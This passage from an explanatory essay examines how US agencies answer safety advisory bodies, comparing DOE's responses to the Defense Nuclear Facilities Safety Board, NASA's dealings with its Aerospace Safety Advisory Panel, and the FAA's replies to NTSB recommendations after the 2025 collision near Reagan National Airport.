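Chu accepted the recommendation in part on February 28, 2011. He wrote that existing plants normally used safety class equipment to keep doses below 25 rem, and that the few exceptions still provided adequate protection through measures such as training, disciplined operations and control of materials. He promised to revise the standard and make clear which parts were mandatory. But he would not commit to putting it in the regulation, and he declined to adopt the Board's criteria for safety class equipment in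 advance, because that would decide the revision's outcome without a technical basis. He also objected to one passage that he thought would require DOE to base decisions on numerical estimates of risk.

The Board reaffirmed the recommendation on April 27 and clarified that controls could include administrative ones, such as operating procedures, and that it was not asking for numerical risk estimates. Thirty days later Chu made his February answer final. He confirmed that all new plants would meet the 25 rem guideline and agreed to set rules for which senior managers had to approve a plant that exceeded it.

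The Board got a clearer standard and a clearer line of responsibility, but not a binding limit for old plants. DOE now lists the recommendation as closed, as it does others it carried out. The unresolved question arose again in the tritium case, where workers' calculated doses were far higher.

### Advice on rules that DOE was already rewriting

In August 2018 DOE proposed changes to Part 830 of its regulations, which governs nuclear safety at its plants. One would end the requirement that DOE approve each contractor's updated safety analysis every year. DOE argued that contractors already needed its approval before doing anything outside the approved analysis, so the annual review made them submit the same changes twice. The Board thought ending the annual approval would weaken DOE's oversight. It also wanted reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of changes to a plant, since a series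 of small changes can alter it considerably even if each one looks acceptable.

The Board commented on the proposal in October 2018 and issued Recommendation 2020-1, which had 11 parts, on February 21, 2020. The Department of Energy (DOE) answered in June with its *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020). It rejected five parts because it was still considering those topics in the rulemaking, and three more because they lay outside it. It accepted the remaining three in part. The final regulation, which DOE published that October, did not include the annual approval.

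DOE had a legal reason for caution, because an agency that has asked the public to comment on a proposed rule should not promise anyone the outcome. But this reason applied only while the rule was pending, and DOE had given the Board's staff the draft final rule two days before it answered the recommendation.

When the Board reaffirmed the recommendation on June 1, 2021, it had to revise it to fit the new regulation. The Board dropped its request that DOE keep the annual approval and asked DOE to require periodic reviews and find out why the annual process had worked badly. Secretary Jennifer Granholm accepted the new version on September 8, 99 days later, although the law allows 30 days for this step.

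Her acceptance covered all 13 parts of the revised recommendation, but the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) qualified it. For the three parts that called for changes to the regulation, DOE promised only to analyze whether to propose any. It agreed to review why the annual process had worked badly but denied that there was a safety concern. It also agreed to check whether contractors had put some facilities in too low a hazard category, but maintained that the Board had not produced enough data to justify the check. An official who wanted to avoid another public rejection could accept almost any recommendation with qualifications like these.

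DOE finished 11 of the 17 milestones in its implementation plan before October 2024, then fell behind on the most important ones. One was a new order, drafted with help from experts in industry, DOE and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, that would turn ambiguous safety guidance into clear requirements. DOE moved the order's deadline from December 27, 2024 to March 31, 2025, according to a list the Board sent it in August 2025. DOE also missed the deadlines for two revised standards, one on sorting plants by hazard and one on reviewing safety analyses. In May 2025 it told the Board that it could not estimate when it would finish until it understood the effects of changes within the department. The Board's *Report to Congress* (2026) noted in January that other parts of the plan depended on these three documents and that DOE had not proposed a revised plan.

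In July 2026 the Board reported that DOE had met none of the commitments due in the previous six months under the Board's open recommendations. By then DOE was rewriting its safety regulations again.

### Acceptance, completion and safety

Recommendation 2012-2, for example, led to changes at Hanford, where waste in double-shell tanks gives off flammable gas that can build up above it. The Board recommended ventilation equipment that met a higher safety standard, and instruments to monitor the air flow in real time. DOE accepted, and in 2016 it proposed portable exhaust units that crews could deploy when something went wrong. The Board agreed that this was consistent with its recommendation. DOE completed every action in its plan in November 2019, and the Board wrote the following July that the work had produced "tangible safety improvements". The Board was judging the results of its own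 advice, but it had also examined the equipment and the plan in detail.

DOE also completed its plan for Recommendation 2012-1, but only after revising the version it had adopted in 2012. The recommendation dealt with plutonium left inside Building 235-F at Savannah River, which a fire could release. Workers cleaned areas that held an estimated 60 percent of the plutonium but removed only 64 percent of what DOE had expected to find there, or about 38 percent of the total if those estimates were right. DOE concluded that more cleaning would not reduce the danger enough and would expose the workers unnecessarily. A new analysis also indicated that the plutonium was much less likely to spread than DOE had thought. DOE revised the plan on June 3, 2020, and the Secretary signed off on its completion later that month. The revision may have been the right decision.

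The accidents that concern the Board are too rare for the accident record to establish whether completed plans made the plants safer. Suppose a building has a 1 in 100 chance of a severe fire each year, and a repair reduces it to 1 in 1,000. The chance of going 30 years without a fire is about 74 percent without the repair (0.99^30) and about 97 percent with it (0.999^30). Thirty years without a fire would therefore be weak evidence that the repair had worked, even though it had cut the annual risk by 90 percent.

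The Board also chooses what to recommend. If it has 20 concerns and makes formal recommendations only about the 10 it expects DOE to accept, its acceptance rate can be 100 percent while DOE ignores the other 10. Something like this seems to have happened with the tritium hazard, which the Board raised for 27 years before making a formal recommendation. Its acceptance rate then fell because it had recommended action on a serious problem, knowing that DOE might refuse.

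The count can also understate the Board's influence, because it leaves out repairs that DOE makes in expectation of a recommendation. It overstates that influence when DOE accepts advice to do what its own engineers had already planned, as sometimes happens. Similarly, DOE's internal studies had anticipated most of the Roddis panel's findings in the 1980s. Measuring the Board's effect properly would require knowing what DOE would have done without it, which the two agencies' correspondence rarely shows.

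### What auditors and DOE say about the Board's effect

Audits of the Board have mostly examined how it runs itself. In 2025 GAO found that the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from GAO and the two 2018 reviewers, and had partly addressed the other five. Most of the recommendations concerned planning, internal controls, morale and the members' working relationships. GAO credited the Board with better procedures and better collaboration with DOE, but did not assess whether the Board's advice had made the weapons plants safer.

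A Board member and staff officials told GAO they worried that DOE would take the Board's letters less seriously without a full Board. DOE officials replied that the Board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. The missed deadlines of 2026 count against that assurance, although DOE's reorganization may have caused some of them.

DOE has described the Board as both useful and expensive. In the 2021 report to Congress, Granholm wrote that the Board's expertise in reviewing safety standards "helps strengthen safety protocols" at the plants. The same report repeated DOE's complaint that the tritium recommendation would divert resources, but did not specify how much money or staff time. DOE objected more specifically to the Hanford mixing tests, saying that realistic tests might require it to make and dispose of large volumes of hazardous imitation waste, possibly at a prohibitive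 cost. When Granholm accepted Recommendation 2020-1, she warned that DOE probably could not fund every safety upgrade in any given budget.

Tracing individual hazards through the Board's site reports would be a better way to judge its effect than counting acceptances. Board inspectors living near five of the sites report weekly on what they see, and Board engineers report monthly on the other five. The Board published these reports on its website, where anyone could check whether a promised repair had happened. After its July 2026 report to Congress, the Board suspended publication of many of its regular reports, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

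## NASA's safety panel, which advises under weaker rules

No law obliges NASA to answer the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP). The Administrator may accept a recommendation, refuse it or ignore it, and need not give a reason. By custom, NASA usually replies in writing and has published a list of its replies.

### What the law requires of NASA

The panel's statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Safety* (2010), puts almost all the duties on the panel. The Administrator appoints up to nine members and may ask them for extra work, but has no duty to respond to their advice.

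The Administrator also renews the panel's charter every two years. The *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* requires the panel to report urgent findings immediately but sets no deadline for NASA to acknowledge or act on them.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs the outside groups that federal agencies consult, includes a duty to respond to advice. According to the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), when a committee that advises the President publishes a report, the President has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. This duty does not cover the NASA panel, which advises an agency head and Congress. An agency head only has to set guidelines for the agency's committees, keep records of their work and appoint an officer to supervise them. Congress created the President's duty 16 years before it wrote a similar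 one for the Secretary of Energy, but it never extended that duty to the panel.

According to NASA's page about the panel, the agency must keep one committee in each house of Congress fully informed of its activities. This duty covers NASA's work in general and is not tied to any particular recommendation.

### The yearly cycle

Members from outside the government are paid by the day. On fact-finding visits, they watch managers make decisions, examine a few pieces of hardware or software closely, and check the conclusions of other review groups. NASA scheduled 90 minutes for the panel's quarterly public meeting on August 31, 2026.

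The panel numbers its recommendations, and 2018-04-01, for example, appears to be the first recommendation from the fourth meeting of 2018. NASA's public list, *Recommendations*, gives the dates of NASA's answers and the panel's replies, and marks most items open or closed. NASA last updated the list in November 2023.

On July 22, 2014, for example, NASA answered seven of the panel's recommendations, which seem to come from an annual report. The panel replied a week later. One recommendation asked for a process for managing risk with clear accountability. NASA sent a second answer to that one in January 2015, and the panel replied again in February. NASA now lists all seven as closed.

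The panel publishes its annual report early the following year and sends copies to the Administrator, the relevant committees of Congress, industry, universities and the press.

NASA runs much of the panel's administration. The Administrator appoints a NASA employee as the panel's executive director, who calls and adjourns every meeting and approves the agenda. The charter estimates the panel's operating costs at $700,000 a year, including up to two staff members. The DNFSB spent about 20 times as much in an average year during its first decade, and it has its own engineers. The 1972 act instructs Congress to protect the advice of any committee it creates from inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members. The panel's statute predates that act, and its main protection against such influence is that no more than four of the nine members may be NASA employees.

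### The resignations of 2003

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back from orbit on February 1, 2003, and all seven astronauts died. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing.

In March the panel urged NASA to build an escape system that would protect a shuttle's crew throughout the flight. According to a news item quoted by the blog NASA Watch, Deputy Administrator Frederick Gregory objected to the panel's wording, which he thought implied that NASA had given up on the problem. The shuttles flew without such a system until they retired in 2011. The cost and the shuttles' short remaining life probably explain why NASA didn't build one, but NASA did not have to publish a refusal or defend it.

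The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the "Columbia board") concluded in its August 2003 report that the panel lacked influence, according to CBS News. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) also described the panel as only "technically" independent, because NASA employees generally made up its support staff.

The Columbia board also recalled a mistaken judgment the panel made in 1996, when NASA was handing most of the shuttle work to a single contractor. The panel reviewed the change and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team reported that the desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk. The Columbia board wrote that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary". A duty to respond would not have helped in 1996, because NASA had no reason to reject a favorable review.

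All nine members of the panel and both of its consultants resigned on September 22. In a letter quoted in NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), the chair, Shirley McCarty, told Administrator Sean O'Keefe that the resignations would leave him and Congress free to reshape the panel. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee had accused the panel of missing danger signs in the shuttle program. According to the news digest *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003), some panel members thought NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough. Both complaints may have been fair, since the panel had approved the 1996 contract and NASA had resisted the escape system.

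### Why the Columbia board wanted more than advice

NASA had received repeated advice about safety before the Columbia accident. After the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 GAO criticized NASA because its field centers' safety offices were funded by the activities they oversaw. GAO favored central funding, which NASA still had not introduced when Columbia was lost.

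The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA, with a voice equal to the program managers'. A 2002 task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, so that it could stop any launch. The Columbia board thought this proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent office should have a veto, in the form of the power to shut down flight preparations.

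One of its models was the Navy's program for preventing submarine flooding. Managers there cannot relax a safety requirement without approval from the organizations that set the technical requirements and check compliance. They are also relatively free of budget pressure. At NASA, program managers had to balance safety against cost and schedule themselves, which left independent advice "inevitably subject to political and administrative pressure".

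Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which reviews rockets for the Air Force from the design stage through launch. Its main product is a letter verifying that a rocket is ready to fly. The Columbia board reported that 2.9 percent of Air Force launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. Differences between the rockets and missions could explain part of the gap. The company's judgment was hard to dismiss because it had 2,200 technical staff and faced no pressure over cost or schedule.

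### How NASA and Congress rebuilt the panel

O'Keefe appointed a new panel on November 18, 2003, under a charter he signed that day. The charter required quarterly reports instead of annual ones and cut members' initial terms to two years, though members could be reappointed for up to the six years allowed by statute. The panel advised the Administrator and, through him, NASA's safety managers. The charter did not mention reporting to Congress.

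The new members included Steven Wallace, who had served on the Columbia board, and Deborah Grubbe, who had been a consultant to it. Joseph Dyer, a retired vice admiral, chaired the panel. In his cover letter to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report* (2004), Dyer told O'Keefe that "NASA's commitment to safety is very obvious to us". Six months earlier, the Columbia board had called NASA's safety culture reactive and complacent. A courteous cover letter is weak evidence of how the panel would do its work, but the contrast shows why Congress might want to hear from the panel directly.

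Congress changed the statute on December 30, 2005. It required the annual report, added safety culture to the panel's remit, made itself a recipient of the panel's advice, and told the panel to evaluate NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations. It did not give the panel a right to an answer.

### The record since 2008

NASA's list contains 127 recommendations from 2008 through 2022, counting each lettered part separately. About 120 are closed. The panel issued 26 each in 2008 and 2009 and 22 in 2010, but only 17 in the eight years from 2015 through 2022. Many of the early ones concerned Constellation, a Moon program that NASA canceled in 2010. The later ones tend to be broader, such as a call for a strategic vision for the whole agency.

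NASA took anywhere from weeks to more than a year to answer the panel's recommendations. It answered all five from the first meeting of 2012 by May 9 of that year, but the earliest listed answer to a 2009 recommendation on robotics dates from May 2011.

Five recommendations were still open in November 2023.

| Recommendation | NASA's answers |
|---|---|
| 2015-05-02, mishaps in human spaceflight | April 2016, March 2017 and March 2018 |
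| 2018-04-01, reducing risk in crewed flight tests | March 2019 |
| 2019-02-01, replacing the spacesuits used for spacewalks | September 2022 |
| 2020-03-01, a lead agency for managing space traffic | None, because the panel addressed it to Congress |
| 2021-05-02, a board of directors for the agency | May 2022 |

The date for the spacesuits may be an error for September 2019, since NASA answered most recommendations sooner. The panel also addressed a matching space traffic recommendation to NASA, which answered it in January 2021, and it is now closed. Neither Congress nor NASA has a duty to reply to the panel.

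A recommendation can be closed even though NASA has not solved the problem. The panel closed a 2017 recommendation about safety audits by replacing it with a new one in 2018. In 2012 it made a recommendation about how to bring the International Space Station down safely at the end of its life, and in 2022 it made another about the deorbit plan. NASA lists both as closed, but the panel's report for 2025 again counted deorbit planning among NASA's significant challenges.

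### Commercial crew and the flight tests

The panel paid particular attention to the commercial crew program, in which NASA pays private companies to carry astronauts to the space station. In 2012 it made a recommendation about how NASA would certify the companies' spacecraft as safe. NASA answered on May 3, and the panel replied in June and October before the item closed. One of the seven recommendations that NASA answered in July 2014 concerned competition in the program. That September NASA awarded contracts to both Boeing and SpaceX, but it had run the program as a competition from the start, so the award does not show that the panel changed NASA's plans.

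In 2018 the panel made two more recommendations about commercial crew, and NASA answered both on March 29, 2019. The recommendation on keeping US access to the space station if the companies fell behind schedule is closed. The recommendation on reducing the risk of crewed test flights was still open in November 2023, more than three years after SpaceX first flew astronauts and seven months before Boeing did.

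Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. After thruster failures, NASA brought the capsule home without them. On February 19, 2026, about 20 months after the launch, Administrator Jared Isaacman presented the findings of an investigation, and NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

Six days after Isaacman's presentation, NASA released the panel's report for 2025, which recommended that NASA require timely declaration of a mishap or a high-visibility close call. NASA had already made the Starliner declaration, so the published recommendation cannot have caused it. The recommendation addressed the delay in making that declaration and what NASA should do next time. The 2015 recommendation also concerned mishaps, and NASA had answered it three times without the item closing.

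### Governance of the whole agency

In 2021 the panel addressed how NASA makes decisions across its centers and programs. It recommended that NASA develop a strategic vision, create a board of directors and run Artemis, the effort to return astronauts to the Moon, as an integrated program. NASA answered the recommendation about the board in May 2022 and the one about Artemis in June.

In 2023 NASA set up the Moon to Mars Program Office, which brought the Artemis work under one management. The panel had asked for something close to this, but Congress had also ordered NASA to create such an office in a law of August 2022. The panel may have helped persuade Congress or NASA, but the law is enough to explain why NASA created the office.

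According to NASA, the panel's report for 2024 credited the agency with continuing progress on vision, governance and program management. The report also listed what NASA still had to do to fulfill the earlier recommendations. A year later, more than four years after its first governance recommendations, the panel recommended that NASA realign how it governs its acquisition strategies for human spaceflight across the agency.

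### The plan for Artemis III

NASA had planned Artemis III as the first landing of astronauts on the Moon since 1972. In the report NASA released on February 25, 2026, the panel judged the mission's risk high. It recommended that NASA re-examine the objectives and design of Artemis III and later missions to find a more balanced approach to risk.

In the same news release, Isaacman welcomed the report but said NASA was "already on the path to implementing change". He listed work under way, including clarifying the plans for Artemis and speeding up proposals for the landing craft. NASA still aimed to return to the lunar surface by 2028.

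On February 27 NASA announced that Artemis III would no longer attempt a landing. It would instead fly in 2027 and practice docking with a commercial lander in Earth orbit, and Artemis IV would attempt the landing in 2028. This went a long way toward meeting the panel's recommendation, since it separated the first tests of the lander from the landing itself. But two days is too short to redesign a mission, and Isaacman had already claimed that the changes were in progress. The panel had met with NASA's managers throughout 2025 and may have influenced the new plan before publishing its report, but neither the dates nor Isaacman's statement shows that it did.

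### What the panel lacks and what it gains

About 94 percent of the recommendations on NASA's list are closed, compared with 95 percent of the DNFSB's. These similar rates are weak evidence about the value of a response duty, because a DNFSB recommendation usually involves far more work and the two agencies close items on different grounds.

Under NASA's weaker rules, outsiders most clearly lose information about refusals. In the tritium case they could check DOE's published reasons, but NASA's list has no category for a refusal. An open item could be something NASA has refused, cannot afford or is slowly carrying out. NASA may explain which in its answers, but it does not have to accept or reject anything in them.

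The panel also can't force a final decision, as the DNFSB can by reaffirming a recommendation. It can only repeat its advice in its next report and hope that a member of Congress takes it up. Deadlines did not make the tritium case quick, but they do let everyone see when an agency is late.

In return, the panel has an easier relationship with the people it advises. According to NASA, Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, asked it for advice on subjects including technical authority and the workforce. Leaders are more likely to use advice they asked for. The panel's members can also watch managers make decisions, and can comment on a spacecraft while engineers are still designing it.

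Because the process is informal, the panel can easily issue recommendations and NASA can easily accept them. The panel has advised NASA on alcohol testing, pilots' flying skills and the funding of wellness facilities, subjects that would hardly justify a notice in the Federal Register. It can use the same simple procedure for small and large matters, whereas the DNFSB came to rely on letters for narrower problems.

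These advantages depend heavily on the Administrator. In principle, the panel's members in 2003 had the same access to NASA's leadership, but several left because they thought nobody was listening. NASA had no deadline for answering them, and they had no refusal they could publish, so resigning was one of the few ways to draw attention to the problem.

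## Who makes an agency act on advice it may refuse

A board that must be answered can draw attention to a problem without its members resigning, because the official's refusal is public. But as the tritium case showed, an agency faces no penalty just for refusing. If having to answer changes what agencies do, it must be because other people read the answers and can make refusing unpleasant.

### From a written refusal to a change of mind

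An official who must answer a recommendation in writing cannot quietly let it lapse, because the reply includes a date, a signature and a reason. The reply puts pressure on the agency only if outsiders use it. A senator can read it aloud at a hearing, a reporter can check it against the agency's budget, a union can raise it with employers, and a victim's lawyer can cite it as evidence that the agency knew about the hazard. An official who expects this may comply, or may work harder on the reasons for refusing.

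Any of these steps can fail. The agency's reply may be so vague that nobody can tell whether it is a refusal. People outside the agency may not care, or may have no way to hurt it if they do. An official who expects to leave within a year may not worry about a hearing two years away.

Officials often accept advice because they agree with it, but one who considered only the consequences for the agency would comply roughly when C < p × D. C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that somebody challenges the refusal, and D is the damage that person can do to the agency. Suppose a refusal has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a fight that would cost the agency the equivalent of $10 million in time, money and goodwill. The expected cost of refusing is $1 million, which may be enough to make the agency change a procedure but not issue a regulation that an industry will resist. A duty to respond mainly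 raises p, by making refusals easy to find. It has little effect on D, which depends on Congress, the courts and the voters.

Congress has its own reasons for relying on outsiders to monitor agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they write rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because they take less time and let legislators get credit for fixing what constituents complain about. A duty to answer advice publicly is a fire alarm, so it works only if someone has both the information and a reason to complain.

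Courts can also put pressure on an agency by rejecting inadequate reasons for its decisions, but mostly when it makes or repeals a regulation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department's highway safety agency, which had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had not adequately explained why, and had not considered requiring airbags alone. The following year the department issued a new rule that phased in the protection.

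A refused safety recommendation does not by itself give anyone a case like that. But anyone may petition an agency to issue the recommended rule, and a court can review the agency's refusal. The Supreme Court stressed in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), however, that judges should defer heavily to the agency in such reviews. A safety board's published findings would supply much of the petitioner's evidence.

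Reasons may also constrain the person who gives them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always broader than the decision it supports, so an official who gives one is to some extent committed to deciding similar cases the same way. If events later show that the reason was wrong, the official has to abandon it publicly. This is a good argument for requiring specific reasons but a much weaker one for requiring only a reply, because an official can avoid the commitment by replying vaguely.

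### When explanations become boilerplate

Researchers have studied this kind of rule most closely in company law. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or publicly explain why they don't. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanations, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined how far 245 non-financial companies followed the UK's corporate governance code from 1998 to 2004, and how they explained their departures from it. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often explained why in standard wording. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that companies in the European Union gave insufficient explanations for more than 60 percent of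 departures. Some said only that they had departed from a recommendation.

In *Comply or Explain* (2006), Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied large UK companies that repeatedly departed from the code and found signs that investors tolerated this when the shares were doing well. Good explanations were still informative. Arcot and Bruno found in a separate paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest.

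The codes resemble safety advice only loosely, because they apply the same provisions to every company, while a safety board writes each recommendation for a particular recipient. But the studies suggest that such a rule can raise compliance and still produce poor explanations, especially if the readers have other priorities. DOE's qualified acceptance of the Board's 2020 recommendation on safety rules was not boilerplate, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it meant yes or no. Someone has to judge whether an answer is good enough, and the NTSB routinely does this.

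### The 90-day rule and the grades

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railroads, highways, pipelines and ships. It cannot issue regulations, so it sends recommendations to whoever can fix the problem.

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply formally to each NTSB recommendation. The Secretary must say whether they intend to adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. If they intend to adopt any of it, the reply must include a proposed timetable, and if they refuse any of it, the reply must give detailed reasons. The NTSB must publish the recommendation and the reply, and since 2024 it has had to publish them in a free online database. The law sets no deadline for finishing the work and has no procedure like the DNFSB's reaffirmation.

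The Secretary must also report every year to Congress and the NTSB on recommendations about airline operations, listing the unfinished ones, the reasons for missed deadlines and the past year's refusals. Congress added this requirement in an August 2010 airline safety law, after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people.

Section 1135 binds only the Secretary. The NTSB also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers, states and the armed forces, but it can only ask them to reply within the same 90 days, or 30 for an urgent recommendation. Its guidance for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, opens the section on replying with "Please respond."

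The NTSB then grades the reply, labeling each recommendation open or closed and usually acceptable or unacceptable as well. A recipient may propose a different solution, and the NTSB decides whether it would achieve the same result. The NTSB calls a response unacceptable if the agency disagrees with the recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). An evasive reply can therefore get the same label as an open refusal. This is an advantage over the British corporate code, under which each shareholder has to judge a company's explanation.

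In July 2026 the department changed its procedures for the first time since 1994. An order signed by Secretary Sean Duffy, DOT 2000.2 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), keeps the 90-day limit and adds a 30-day limit for urgent recommendations, which section 1135 does not mention. The department's agencies must meet the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the Secretary's policy office about serious disagreements, including recommendations stalled over regulatory costs. This should make it harder for an agency to refuse a recommendation without the department's leaders knowing.

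The order also changes the wording of a refusal. Section 1135 uses the word "refuse", while the order has agencies "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". An internal order cannot override the law, so agencies still have to give reasons. But "barriers" suggests that an agency would like to comply and cannot. If agencies adopt this language, readers will find it harder to tell when an agency simply disagrees with the advice.

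### How often the NTSB gets its way

The NTSB closed 125 recommendations in 2025, 113 of them (90 percent) as acceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That rate excludes open recommendations. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard remained open with an unacceptable response.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable (2025) | Closed, unacceptable (2025) | Open, unacceptable response |
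|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
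| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

In the table, the highway safety agency has no recommendations closed as unacceptable but the most open recommendations with unacceptable responses, so its closure rate alone would make it look as if it responds well to recommendations.

The figures also allow a rough comparison between recipients with and without a legal duty to reply. The Transportation Department's agencies, which have the duty, had 27 acceptable closures and six unacceptable ones, or 82 percent acceptable. All other recipients, including the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had 86 acceptable and six unacceptable, or 93 percent. The lower rate for agencies with the duty does not mean that the duty backfires, because the NTSB often asks a company to rewrite a manual or retrain its staff, while it asks federal agencies for regulations that bind whole industries.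 The comparison suggests that the size of the request matters more than whether the recipient has to answer.

Over a longer period, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, has a worse record. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, journalists at InvestigateTV and Indiana University, counted 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. For nearly 25 percent of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation, judging the FAA's response unacceptable, or replaced it with a new one after a later crash. A replacement may be stricter than the original, but in both cases the FAA had not done what the NTSB first asked. About a third of the 187 recommendations still open had unacceptable responses, and 15 had been open for more than a decade.

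The journalists also searched the correspondence on FAA responses that the NTSB had graded unacceptable. At least 29 files mentioned cost-benefit analysis, and 90 contained the word "cost". Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told them that the White House budget office reviews the FAA's proposed rules and that the FAA must weigh their costs against their benefits. But the NTSB, he said, can recommend whatever it thinks safest. This difference explains many refusals without any bad faith. So in these cases the NTSB's grade measures how far the FAA followed its advice, not whether the FAA was wrong.

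The NTSB seems to influence companies and agencies even before they have a recommendation to answer. In 2025 it recorded 356 "safety actions", changes they made while an investigation was still under way, an increase of 84 percent. After a light rail car hit a bumping post at the end of a line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the local transit agency cut the speed limit on approach to such stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Boston's transit agency began putting cameras on all its streetcars after investigators could not establish why an operator had gone through a double red signal. These agencies may have acted because they expected a recommendation, or because the investigators persuaded them.

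### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft and was the deadliest US air disaster since 2001.

Before the DCA mid-air collision, a working group recommended moving or removing a helicopter corridor called Route 4 after an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Route charts allowed as little as 75 feet of vertical clearance between the helicopter's path and the jet's.

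In March 2025, less than two months after the crash, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to close part of Route 4 and to restrict helicopters near two of the airport's runways. The NTSB reported that Duffy acted on them immediately. The FAA closed that section of the route and published an interim rule in January 2026. The NTSB deserves only some of the credit. Bedford told senators in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* that the FAA had restricted helicopters in the region right after the accident, so the NTSB was asking it to go further with restrictions it had already begun.

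The final report, adopted at the end of January 2026, made 50 more recommendations, most of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The FAA's replies appeared on the NTSB's website on May 18, the last day of the 90-day window and the day before Bedford was due to testify in the Senate. The Air Current, a trade publication, found many of them noncommittal. The FAA was "reviewing" or "evaluating" some recommendations without indicating whether or when it would do what the NTSB had asked. A spokesperson told the publication that the FAA had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027.

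The deadline gave senators new material for the hearing. Fox 5 DC's *FAA official acknowledges warning signs before deadly DCA crash* (2026) reported that Bedford told them the FAA was working to comply with 19 of the 35 recommendations. He also admitted that the airspace had been badly designed and that the FAA had data showing this. A press release from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Rips FAA Administrator for Failing to Implement Urgent NTSB Safety Recommendations*, shows how an opposition politician can use a list of unfinished recommendations.

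Most of the argument since then has been about ADS-B In, a technology that shows pilots the traffic around them. It receives position broadcasts from ADS-B Out, which aircraft in busy airspace must already carry. The FAA does not require ADS-B In. An NTSB simulation indicated that with ADS-B In, the jet's crew would have heard one alert 59 seconds before the collision and another 35 seconds before it.

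The NTSB has pressed for an ADS-B In requirement since February 2008. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, it recommended the equipment for commuter and charter aircraft. The FAA agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage voluntary use. When the NTSB objected in 2022, the FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing requirements were adequate, and it repeated that position in 2024. The FAA had followed the response procedure and its reasons were on the public record, but they became embarrassing only after the 2025 collision.

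In its May 2026 reply, the FAA promised to "initiate rulemaking to address equipage" but added that new legislation could affect the timing and approach. The NTSB did not accept this as a commitment to require ADS-B In. On September 14, according to Shepardson, it announced that 11 of the FAA's 33 answers to the final report were unacceptable. The journalists had found the same proportion, one in three, among the FAA's older open recommendations, though the two groups are not strictly comparable because the new replies were only four months old. By the NTSB's ratings, the FAA's answers were not noticeably better even after the deadliest US crash in more than two decades.

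### Whether Congress's bills carried out the advice

Bedford said in July that the FAA could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. That preference is practical, because a regulator that acts alone has to show that the benefits justify the cost and then face airlines and aircraft owners who disagree. An order from Congress would largely settle the question, so the NTSB needed Congress to legislate as well as criticize.

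In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included an ADS-B In requirement. The bill fell one vote short in the House, where it needed a two-thirds majority under a fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). House committees had their own bill, the ALERT Act.

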